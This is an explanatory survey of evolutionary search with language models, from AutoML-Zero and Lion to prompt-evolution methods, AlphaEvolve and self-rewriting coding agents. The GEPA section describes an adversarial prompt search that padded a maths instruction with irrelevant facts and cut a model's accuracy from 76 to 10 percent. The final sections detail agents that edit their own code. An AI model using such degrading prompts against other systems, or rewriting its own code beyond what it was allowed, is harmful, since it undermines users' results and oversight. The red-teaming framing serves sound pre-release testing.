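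They asked for experiments that would separate the contribution of the search space from that of the search method. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual explanation for their result, which is that people had built the existing search spaces to be "dense with good solutions". The ImageNet figures fit this. Evolution and reinforcement learning, searching the same space, produced networks that scored 0.1 points apart, both more than a point above the best hand-designed network. Part of that lead came from better training, since one technique alone added 0.3 points.

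The first of three replies is that Li and Talwalkar did not rerun regularized evolution, and that evolution did beat random search when Google ran the two side by side. Li and Talwalkar object that Google's random search trained every candidate the slow way. But Google's evolutionary search did too, so the comparison does show that selection helped at a fixed number of evaluations. It leaves open whether random search with faster scoring would have caught up.

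Random search was not very reliable either. A second run on Penn Treebank, with different random seeds, reached a perplexity of 56.5, and the change from the first run was larger than the gap between the methods. Six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92 percent error, a little worse than DARTS.

The third reply is that the objection holds only for carefully built search spaces. Where good designs are rare, random search should fail and evolution should help more. I think this is the strongest of the three replies because its prediction is testable, and AutoML-Zero was a test of it.

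### Evolving a whole learning algorithm

AutoML-Zero started from empty programs. Each program had a Setup part that prepares the memory, a Predict part that maps an input to an answer, and a Learn part that adjusts the memory after the program receives the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations, mostly high-school mathematics such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. The list excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change one of its arguments, or randomise a whole part. The search used regularized evolution and ran on as many as 10,000 processes for five days.

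Good programs were rare. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, random search found one acceptable program in about ten million, and evolution succeeded about five times as often. The gap widened on harder tasks, and when a small neural network generated the data, random search found no acceptable programs while evolution still did.

The program that evolution found depended on the tasks in the fitness function. When there was only one task, the winning program copied the hidden network by writing its weights directly into the code. This no longer worked with a hundred tasks that all needed different weights, and evolution arrived at gradient descent.

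The search then ran on pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, with other pairs held out for choosing among the winning programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer neural network on the held-out pairs. The best program reached 84.1 percent accuracy on the final test images, against 82.2 percent for the two-layer network, which was an achievement because the search did not start from a neural network. Its accuracy was still well short of the best image classifiers of 2020, because the search space could not express some of their essential techniques.

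The raw code was hard to read, and people did a good deal of work on it:

- A program stripped out instructions that had no effect, and the researchers then looked for snippets that kept appearing in independent runs.
- They deleted such a snippet to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted it into simpler programs to see whether accuracy rose. Biologists study genes in much the same way.
- They looked for constants in disguise. A program might use the square of some vector as its learning rate, the size of each training step, only because the number came out about right on the search tasks. It would fail on other tasks until someone replaced it with an adjustable setting.

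This analysis turned up several known techniques, including adding noise to the input and averaging the weights over time. It also showed that evolution adapted to the task. A shrinking learning rate appeared in 30 of 30 runs when the team allowed little training time, but in only 3 of 30 when it allowed plenty. With ten image classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs derived the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, and Real and colleagues say they do not know why.

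### Lion, and what people took out of it

Three years later a Google team applied a similar search to one component, the optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. The usual choice was AdamW. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, filled the starting population with copies of AdamW and let regularized evolution edit the code using 45 mathematical functions. Random search failed here too, with the best of more than two million random programs performing much worse than AdamW. The evolutionary search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPU chip, Google's processor for machine learning.

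To keep evaluations under twenty minutes, the search trained very small networks. Programs could therefore keep improving on the small tasks while getting worse on large ones, and in half of 50 runs this started early. So the team tested promising programs on tasks ten times larger, then a hundred times larger, and dropped any that no longer beat the baseline.

The program that came through had twelve statements, after software had removed the ones that did nothing. People reduced it to six.

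| In the evolved program | What the team did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the gradient, then takes its arcsine | Removed both steps | Quality did not drop |
| Divides the average m by the square root of m² | Replaced this with "take the sign of m" | The result is always +1 or −1 |
| Keeps two running averages, m and v | Kept one | The two collapse into one (below) |
| Stores a hyperbolic cosine in m | Removed it | The next step overwrites m |

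The third row takes some algebra. Write g for the new gradient and round the evolved constants to 0.9 and 1.1. The program computes

m = 0.9·v + 0.1·g

v_new = 1.1·m − 0.1·g

Substituting the first line into the second gives v_new = 0.99·v + 0.01·g, so v is an ordinary running average and m doesn't need to be stored. The resulting algorithm, Lion, mixes the stored average with the new gradient at each step, moves every weight by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of that mixture, and updates the average. Like AdamW, it also shrinks the weights slightly.

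The rounding matters a little. The evolved constants, 0.899 and 1.109, give 0.997 rather than the rounded 0.99, so the evolved version averages over about three times as many past steps. The optimiser that the team tested and published is therefore a close variant of the search's winner, and the search never scored that variant.

The simplified program is easier to read, and it also saves memory by storing one average instead of two. In one case, training fitted on eight chips where AdamW needed sixteen. Users could also work out from the formula how to set Lion up. Every weight moves by the full step, so the total change is larger than with AdamW, and Lion needs a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay.

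Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one standard network from 75.5 to 77.4 percent, and Google deployed it in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Chen and colleagues report that its advantage shrinks with small training batches or heavily altered training images, and that on some large language and image-text datasets the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant.

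### Language models as designers: ASI-Arch

The mutations in all these searches were random edits. Researchers have since used language models to write the changes, which lets them search over ordinary code without a special encoding.

ASI-Arch, from a group based mainly in Shanghai, applied this to linear attention. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each word (or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention uses a fixed-size memory instead, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. The search started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed linear attention network.

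The first version of the paper had the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It announced 106 record-setting architectures and compared them to Move 37, a famous surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo. A forum post, *ASI-ARCH*, called the tone "pure hype", expected some of the designs to be duds, and still thought the system a very powerful tool for a small team. The later version has a calmer title and counts 105. In it, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe the loop:

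1. A language model reads the code of a parent from the ten best candidates, summaries of four others, and relevant notes from a library that people had compiled from about 100 research papers. It writes a new architecture and a reason for it.
2. Other checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or contain errors.
3. The system trains the network at a small size, 20 million weights, and a language model repairs the code if it crashes.
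4. Another language model analyses the result and stores its conclusions for later rounds.

The fitness function averages the improvement in training error, the improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's score for qualities such as novelty and elegance. The formula flattens large gains in the first two, so the model's score counts for more as the search goes on. That score rose steadily throughout the search, which might mean that the designs got better or that they increasingly fit what the model scores highly.

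The search tried 1,773 architectures, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet at the small size. About 150 were tested again at 340 million weights, where 105 set records, and five of those had a final test at 1.3 billion. The full project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Random programs in AutoML-Zero succeeded about once in ten million tries on a trivial task. Here three in four candidates beat the baseline, so the old objection applies again. The search owes much of its success to the language model and its library, as AmoebaNet did to its expert-built cell. Xu and colleagues' own analysis supports this. They had a language model trace the ideas in the 105 best designs, and it attributed 49 percent to the human literature, 45 percent to lessons from earlier rounds and under 7 percent to original invention.

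In the final test, the best design averaged 52.0 percent over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba2, a strong hand-designed rival. There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- Most of the gain was on benchmarks that had guided the search. The best design gained 1.5 points on those and about 0.25 on six new ones. Over all five finalists the gains were 0.77 and 0.29.
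- Differences of one point are not stable in this set-up. Gated DeltaNet, another hand-designed network, was 0.9 points ahead of DeltaNet at 340 million weights and 0.9 behind it on the same seven benchmarks at 1.3 billion.
- The finalists cost more to run. They trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 percent more memory, so a comparison at equal cost would be less favourable.

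Replication is also limited. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, so it isn't an independent replication. Xu and colleagues reran the process twice with a different language model. The two runs followed similar paths, but each produced only 120 results.

The ASI-Arch paper presents the system as AI research carried out by AI, and its first version encouraged bigger claims by drawing a comparison with AlphaGo's Move 37. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, in which each gain makes the next one easier. The new architectures in ASI-Arch never became part of the language models that proposed them.

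*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a more recent search on the same problem that used far fewer trials, with only 63 candidate evaluations. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory that supplies the same context whatever the query. This memory learns first, and the main memory then learns to correct the remaining error. The paper reports that the design beat three hand-designed rivals at the model sizes used in the search and remained effective at about 1.3 billion weights.

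### EVOM, and whether selection still matters

If a language model has already learned what good architectures look like, evolution might add little to asking it many times. ASI-Arch's main comparison was with another evolutionary system, so it didn't test this possibility. *EVOM* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2026) compared evolution with repeated sampling from the model.

EVOM designs networks for reinforcement learning, where a simulated robot learns by trial and error. Each candidate is a program defining two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward lies ahead. A language model writes the first 16 candidates. In each of 20 generations, it produces 16 more, half by editing one parent and half by merging two, and the best 16 of the 32 survive. Candidates train for 100,000 steps during the search, and the winner then trains from scratch for five million. The search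 therefore takes about as many training steps as seven full runs.

The table gives the average reward in the final test on two simulated walking robots, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| EVOM, population 16 | 4,652 ± 747 | 5,381 ± 1,358 |
| Standard hand-designed network | 2,517 ± 366 | 1,691 ± 495 |
| Same language model, no parents or selection | 988 ± 3 | 3,613 ± 1,953 |
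| EVOM, edits only | 2,375 ± 1,290 | 3,456 ± 2,031 |
| EVOM, population 8 | 2,236 ± 972 | 2,341 ± 1,380 |
| EVOM, population 32 | 2,988 ± 1,083 | 2,798 ± 304 |

Selection clearly helped on Ant. On HalfCheetah it also did better on average, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs and the results varied widely.

The last two rows are more worrying. Doubling the population doubles the computing and should help, but it cut the reward by about a third on one robot and nearly half on the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger populations rely more on the noisy 100,000-step scores. If so, a population of 16 may be a good compromise, but its three runs may also just have been lucky. They also point out that the short test favours networks that learn fast and then stop improving.

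The hand-designed baseline was also weak. It was a default network with two layers of 64 units, while EVOM's winner for HalfCheetah was deeper and wider. The experiments don't include a hand-designed network of similar size, so enlarging the default network may produce some of the gain.

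## How are prompts and programs evolved with a language model?

ASI-Arch and EVOM had language models edit the code of neural networks. The same approach works on any component that a language model can read and write, including ordinary programs and prompts (the written instructions given to a language model).

### What changes when a model writes the mutations

Suppose a search is trying to improve the prompt "Classify the review as positive or negative". Replacing a random word might give "Classify the review as positive or umbrella", and most other random replacements would be just as useless. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *EvoPrompt* that standard mutation and crossover change each element separately, while the words of a prompt depend on each other. A language model asked for a variant might write "Decide whether the customer was happy with the product", which changes nearly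 every word but keeps the meaning. A language model can therefore make large changes that still produce a working prompt, while large random changes almost always fail.

The model can also use more information than a score. A failed test usually produces an error message, and a wrong answer often comes with the reasoning that led to it. A traditional search uses only the score, but a language model can read the error message and propose a fix for that particular fault.

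The drawback is that the model's habits affect the search. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) tried showing a model the current prompts with their scores and asking for better ones. The model failed to interpret the scores and copied entries from the list. Without the scores, it tended to produce prompts similar to the last ones listed. The researchers eventually sorted the list from worst to best but told the model that it ran from best to worst, because this made the new prompts more varied. Newer models probably handle scores better, but a search still has to be designed around its model's quirks.

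Language models also have a less obvious habit of preferring standard practice. In Google DeepMind's published illustration of AlphaEvolve, the model replaces the optimiser Adam with AdamW and comments that AdamW is generally better. The same swap appears in a real AlphaEvolve run on matrix multiplication. The edit is sensible, and random mutation would rarely find it. But a model presumably proposes common ideas more often than rare ones, and selection can only choose among the candidates it gets. The search may therefore try a much narrower range of candidates than its encoding allows.

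### Promptbreeder

Promptbreeder, from Google DeepMind, evolves both the prompts and the instructions for mutating them. Each candidate contains two task-prompts, which the system applies to a question one after the other, and a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to change the task-prompts. One of the initial mutation-prompts was "Make a variant of the prompt."

The population has 50 candidates. The system picks two at random, scores them on training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. If P is a task-prompt, M a mutation-prompt and + means joining two texts, the basic steps are

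new P = model(M + P)

new M = model(H + M)

where H is a fixed instruction, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The system applies each new mutation-prompt to the candidate's task-prompt immediately. Mutation-prompts have no score of their own in selection, so they spread only when the task-prompts beside them do well.

The system uses nine mutation operators equally often, including these two. Others generate a prompt from the problem description alone, extend a list of a candidate's best ancestors, or infer a likely instruction from a correct solution.

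On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9 percent accuracy with Google's PaLM 2-L model. Its winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION". The best hand-written strategy in the comparison reached 60.5 percent with the same model, and another automatic method reached 80.2 percent. On a hate-speech dataset, two long evolved prompts scored 89 percent, and a one-line instruction written by a person scored 80 percent.

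It is less clear how much the evolution of mutation-prompts contributed. Fernando and colleagues report that removing any of the self-referential parts nearly always lowered the score, but the most valuable part was the initial rewording of the task, which happens before any selection. The scores that guided the search were also noisy, because each came from 100 random questions. A prompt that is right 80 percent of the time will score below 76 or above 84 on roughly a quarter of such batches, so the choice between similar prompts must often have been close to random.

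### EvoPrompt

EvoPrompt, from researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, keeps its mutation instructions fixed and starts from existing human-written prompts, plus some written by a model. In one version, which is an ordinary genetic algorithm, roulette-wheel selection picks two parent prompts, the model combines them and alters the result, and the best half of the old and new prompts survives.

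The other version adapts differential evolution, a method for candidates that are lists of numbers. It makes a new list by taking one candidate, a, and adding a scaled difference between two others: a + F·(b − c). EvoPrompt does the equivalent with words:

1. The model finds the parts that differ between two prompts in the population.
2. It rewrites only those parts.
3. It works them into the best prompt found so far.
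4. It crosses the result with an existing prompt, and the system keeps whichever of the old and new prompts scores higher.

The reasoning is that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps and should stay. Some evidence supports this. When Guo and colleagues let the model rewrite everything in the two prompts, accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.6 to 69.9 percent.

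The gains over hand-written prompts were uneven. On the subjectivity task, the hand-written prompt scored 49.8 percent with a small open model, no better than guessing between two answers, and the evolved prompt scored almost 26 points higher. On customer reviews, where the hand-written prompt already scored 91.4 percent, the same version gained nothing. The subjectivity task accounted for about half of that version's total gain across seven classification tasks.

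Choosing parents by roulette wheel made little difference. It scored 49.9 percent on one dataset, compared with 48.7 percent for choosing them at random. This is expected, because roulette-wheel selection is nearly random when the scores are close together. Most of the selection happens when the system discards the worse half of the candidates.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, relies more heavily on the model's ability to interpret failures. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each step. One such system answers questions that need more than one document. It searches once, summarises the results, writes a second search query and then answers.

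GEPA divides its training tasks into a feedback set, for finding faults, and a selection set, for comparing candidates. A round goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the pool, by a rule explained below, and choose one of its prompts to work on. The prompts take turns.
2. Run the parent on a few tasks from the feedback set. Record what each step received and produced, including the model's reasoning, along with any written feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria.
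3. Show all of this to a language model, together with the current prompt. The model works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks. If the average score doesn't improve, discard it.
5. If it does improve, add the new candidate to the pool with a record of its parent, and score it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

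The rule for choosing parents favours candidates that are the best on at least one task. Suppose the pool has three candidates and the selection set has three tasks.

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 2 in 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1 in 3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 | none |

A scores highest on tasks 1 and 3, and B scores highest on task 2. C ties with A on task 3 but can't become a parent, because A is at least as good on every task. B has the lowest average but can still become a parent, because its prompt contains something useful for task 2 that A's lacks.

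With this rule, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts across four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. It gained 6.1 points when it always chose the candidate with the best average instead. In the run illustrated in the paper, this greedy version found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it without success.

In the document system, the starting prompt for the second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. The evolved prompt states that the first search has usually covered only one part of the question, that the new query should target what is missing, and that rephrasing the question is a mistake. It also includes advice for specific cases, such as a question about a region's population when the first document covers only one parish.

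### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to adapt a model to a task like this. It runs the system many times and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. GEPA does not change the weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on Qwen3 8B, and gave GRPO 24,000 runs for each task.

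| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

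GEPA did better on five of the six tasks and averaged 54.9, compared with 48.9 for GRPO. Its largest gains came on the two tasks that involve searching for documents, where a prompt can describe how the system works. GRPO did better on competition maths, perhaps because written advice can't supply much mathematical skill. But that test has only thirty problems, and the gap is about two of them.

The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO counts only the 678 runs GEPA needed to reach its best prompt on IFBench. No one could know at that point that further search wouldn't find a better prompt, and GEPA's full budget there was 3,593 runs, about one seventh of GRPO's. The comparison also favours methods that learn quickly. The paper says recent projects have given GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of runs, and here GRPO ended slightly below its starting point on IFBench.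 The result therefore supports GEPA when the number of runs is limited, but is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning could do with a large budget. A later audit examined how well GEPA's gains hold up.

Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points without any changes, so they were not just fitted to one model's quirks. GEPA's optional crossover step, which takes the best version of each prompt from two lineages, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about one point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two.

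The team also reversed the goal of the search, rewarding prompts that made a model fail while still describing the task correctly. The winning prompt added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary maths instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025, which the search had not used, fell from 76 to 10 percent. In most of its responses, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving an answer. The same loop can therefore improve or damage a system, depending only on the score. Developers can use such prompts to find weaknesses before release.

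### FunSearch

Programs suit this kind of search because a computer can run them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies FunSearch, the main forerunner of AlphaEvolve, to problems including the cap set problem. The goal of that problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three lie on a line.

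FunSearch evolved only one short function, which assigned a priority to each point. A fixed program, written by people, built the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that didn't complete a line, so even a bad function produced a valid set. Each prompt to the model contained two earlier functions, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the opening line of version 2. This format takes advantage of the model's tendency to continue a pattern.

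FunSearch also kept separate populations, called islands. It periodically emptied the worse half of them and restarted each with a good candidate from one of the remaining islands. After about a million samples from a fairly small model, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. The user provides a working program, which can be very crude, and puts special comments around the blocks that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next:

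1. **Prompt assembly.** The system takes a parent from its database, along with several other past programs, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers. The system can also vary the wording at random and include instructions that a model has suggested. Those instructions evolve in a database of their own, much like Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts.
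2. **Generation.** In the 2025 version, two of Google's Gemini models shared the work. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.
3. **Editing.** The model normally returns a diff, a list of changes that each give the exact passage to find and the text to put in its place. AlphaEvolve then makes the substitutions. For very short programs, the model can write out the whole block again.
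4. **Staged evaluation.** Each new program first gets a small, cheap test that catches broken code. It moves on to harder tests only if it does well enough on the earlier ones.
5. **Storage.** The program goes into the database with its scores and output. The database borrows from FunSearch's islands and from a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind.

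Staged evaluation can save a lot of computing. Suppose a full test takes ten hours and a six-minute test can rule out nine candidates in ten. Testing 1,000 candidates then takes 1,100 hours instead of 10,000. The risk, as with EVOM, is that a short test favours designs that do well early. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from its models, compared with around a million for FunSearch, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single program.

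Users can optimize for several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves the one score the user cares about, possibly because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, but this brings back some of the subjectivity that an automatic test avoids.

The team tested which parts of the search matter by removing them one at a time on a matrix multiplication problem. The parts were evolution (without it, the model always started from the original program), background information, evolved instructions, the stronger model, and the ability to change more than one function. Each change made the results clearly worse. On a second problem, about packing spheres, the team removed only evolution and background information, and removing either one again made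 the results worse.

So selection still helps when a strong model writes the mutations, at least on these two problems. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison included a better baseline than the "no evolution" version, such as a model that keeps revising its own latest program. The evidence is also limited to problems with exact scores, and the team reports no such comparison for its work on Google's infrastructure.

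### 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

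AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of real or complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The reduction grows when a program applies the method to blocks within blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the number of multiplications falls from about 282 million to 255 million. *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) mentions an older method by Winograd that also takes 48, but that method assumes that a·b always equals b·a. This holds for numbers but not for blocks, so the older method can't be applied repeatedly like this.

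Any method of this kind has the form

AB = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + L₂(A)·R₂(B)·P₂ + … + L_r(A)·R_r(B)·P_r

Each L is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and each R is a weighted sum of the entries of B. The product of an L and its R is one of the r multiplications, and the table P determines how that product contributes to the answer. With r = 48, there are 2,304 coefficients to find, and they must satisfy 4,096 equations.

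AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the coefficients by gradient descent from random starting values, rather than evolving the coefficients directly. The evaluator ran each program many times and recorded the smallest r it reached and the fraction of runs that reached it. Recording the fraction gave partial credit to programs that were becoming more reliable but had not yet set a record.

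Gradient descent produces values like 0.4998, which multiply matrices only approximately, and it isn't always possible to tidy them up afterwards. A simpler case shows why. The combination of two cubes

((x + εy)³ − x³)/ε = 3x²y + 3εxy² + ε²y³

gets as close to 3x²y as one likes when ε is small enough, but writing 3x²y exactly takes three cubes. Matrix multiplication has approximate shortcuts of the same kind. An evaluator that tolerated small errors could therefore announce a record for a method that doesn't exist in exact form, and selection would then favour programs that are good at finding near misses.

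AlphaEvolve's evaluator avoided this by rounding every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, then checking whether the equations held exactly. The prompt included an instruction to aim for such values. The evolved program, which took 15 mutations, includes a penalty that grows during the run and pushes the coefficients towards these values. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying out the 48 terms, without trusting the language models or the program. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses finding a method with 47 terms as an open challenge, is just as strict, accepting 1/2 as a coefficient but not 0.5. In August 2026, the record was still 48.

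The exact check guarantees that the method is correct, but the score is based only on the number of multiplications, which is a proxy for speed. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers, and *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) notes that complex arithmetic takes more computation and can limit the practical benefit. Mathematicians have since found an equivalent method that uses ordinary fractions.

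The system improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix in total. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Outside mathematicians suggested many of the problems and advised on how to set them up, so the results also reflect their skill.

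### What Google says it has changed

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the systems that train and run its AI models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported the first results, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added more that May. All figures below are Google's own.

| Component | Result according to Google | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity on average | 2025 |
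| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | Runs 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a core routine in transformers | Runs up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Rules for what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage) | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
| Spanner, Google's database system | 20% less extra data written to storage | 2026 |
| Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | 2026 |

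The data-centre rule is the best documented. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes mainly to the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 80 percent of the processor and 20 percent of the memory scores −5.25. The rule therefore avoids machines where one resource would run out while the other sits idle.

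Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after its release matched the simulator's results. The rule ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found can run the job, so a bad ranking would waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

For the training result, AlphaEvolve changed only how the code divides large matrices into smaller pieces, and engineers also checked the new rule on matrix shapes kept out of the search. The two percentages imply that this code accounts for roughly a twentieth of Gemini's training time. The estimate of labour saved is less precise, since the white paper reports a reduction from several months to days, while the announcement from the same week reports one from weeks to days.

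The 2026 figures are harder to judge because the announcement gives no experiments or baselines for them. It reports that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its TPU chips, and quotes chief scientist Jeff Dean on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation. If this is the circuit from the 2025 white paper, the praise is generous, since Novikov and colleagues described that change as a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and other design software independently found the same improvement. Human experts checked the circuit and the new FlashAttention code.

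AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training also helps produce the next AlphaEvolve. ASI-Arch had no such feedback loop. In 2025 the AlphaEvolve team called these gains moderate and said each cycle of the loop takes months.

Google also had a commercial reason to publish the 2026 figures. It had offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers since December 2025, and the May announcement included their results. The payments company Klarna, for example, had doubled the training speed of a large model. On 9 July, Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that every Google Cloud customer could use it. Customers supply a starting algorithm and their goals, so the quality of the evaluator now depends on them.

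## How are agents evolved when they rewrite their own code?

AlphaEvolve rewrites programs that people give it but does not change its own code. An agent is also a program, though, and its scaffold (the code, tools and prompts around the language model) is text that the agent itself or another agent can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes editing the scaffold from updating the model's weights, and notes that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse. None of the systems in this section update the weights.

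The idea of programs rewriting their own code is older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could change and test. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune unproductive rules. Current systems mostly use a benchmark for this instead.

### A fixed designer, or an agent that edits itself

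In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a meta-agent writes new agents and a benchmark scores them. The meta-agent reads the archive of results before it writes the next agent, but it never changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) explains that the meta-agent also edits only a single function, in a small language designed for expressing prompting schemes.

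The SICA agent rewrites itself, without a separate designer. It starts with tools for opening and overwriting files and running commands, and it can edit all of its own Python code. Each new version runs on a set of benchmarks. The best version so far then reads the archive of earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes the next version. This is meant to make the gains compound, because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself.

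"Best" depends on a formula that combines success, cost and time:

score = 0.5·p + 0.25·(1 − cost/$10) + 0.25·(1 − time/300 seconds)

Here p is the benchmark score between 0 and 1. Costs above $10 per problem count as $10, and the score is halved if the agent runs out of time. By this formula, an agent that gave up instantly on every problem would score 0.5, the same as one that solved everything but used the full $10 and nearly all of the 300 seconds. The search did not move toward agents that give up, although the formula allowed it.

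Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model fees, SICA went from solving 17 percent to 53 percent of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, an agent tries to fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and the repaired code is then tested. SICA's score did not rise steadily. It fell from 44 percent in round 12 to 27 percent in round 13, then rose to 53 percent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points for scores near 50 percent, so noise may explain some of these swings but not the whole gain.

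The useful changes were practical, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. The search found very little that helped on maths and science questions. The model o3-mini by itself scored 87 and 79 percent on the two tests, while the agent built around it averaged 76 percent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude additions meant to encourage reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

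### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark score and added an archive of earlier agents.

The archive starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite whole files. Each round goes as follows:

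1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, and so do agents with fewer working children.
2. Look for a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request to a programmer.
3. The parent implements the feature in its own code, which produces a child.
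4. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 percent of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140, for 200 in total.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In the first step, the weight of an agent with score α and n working children is

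w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

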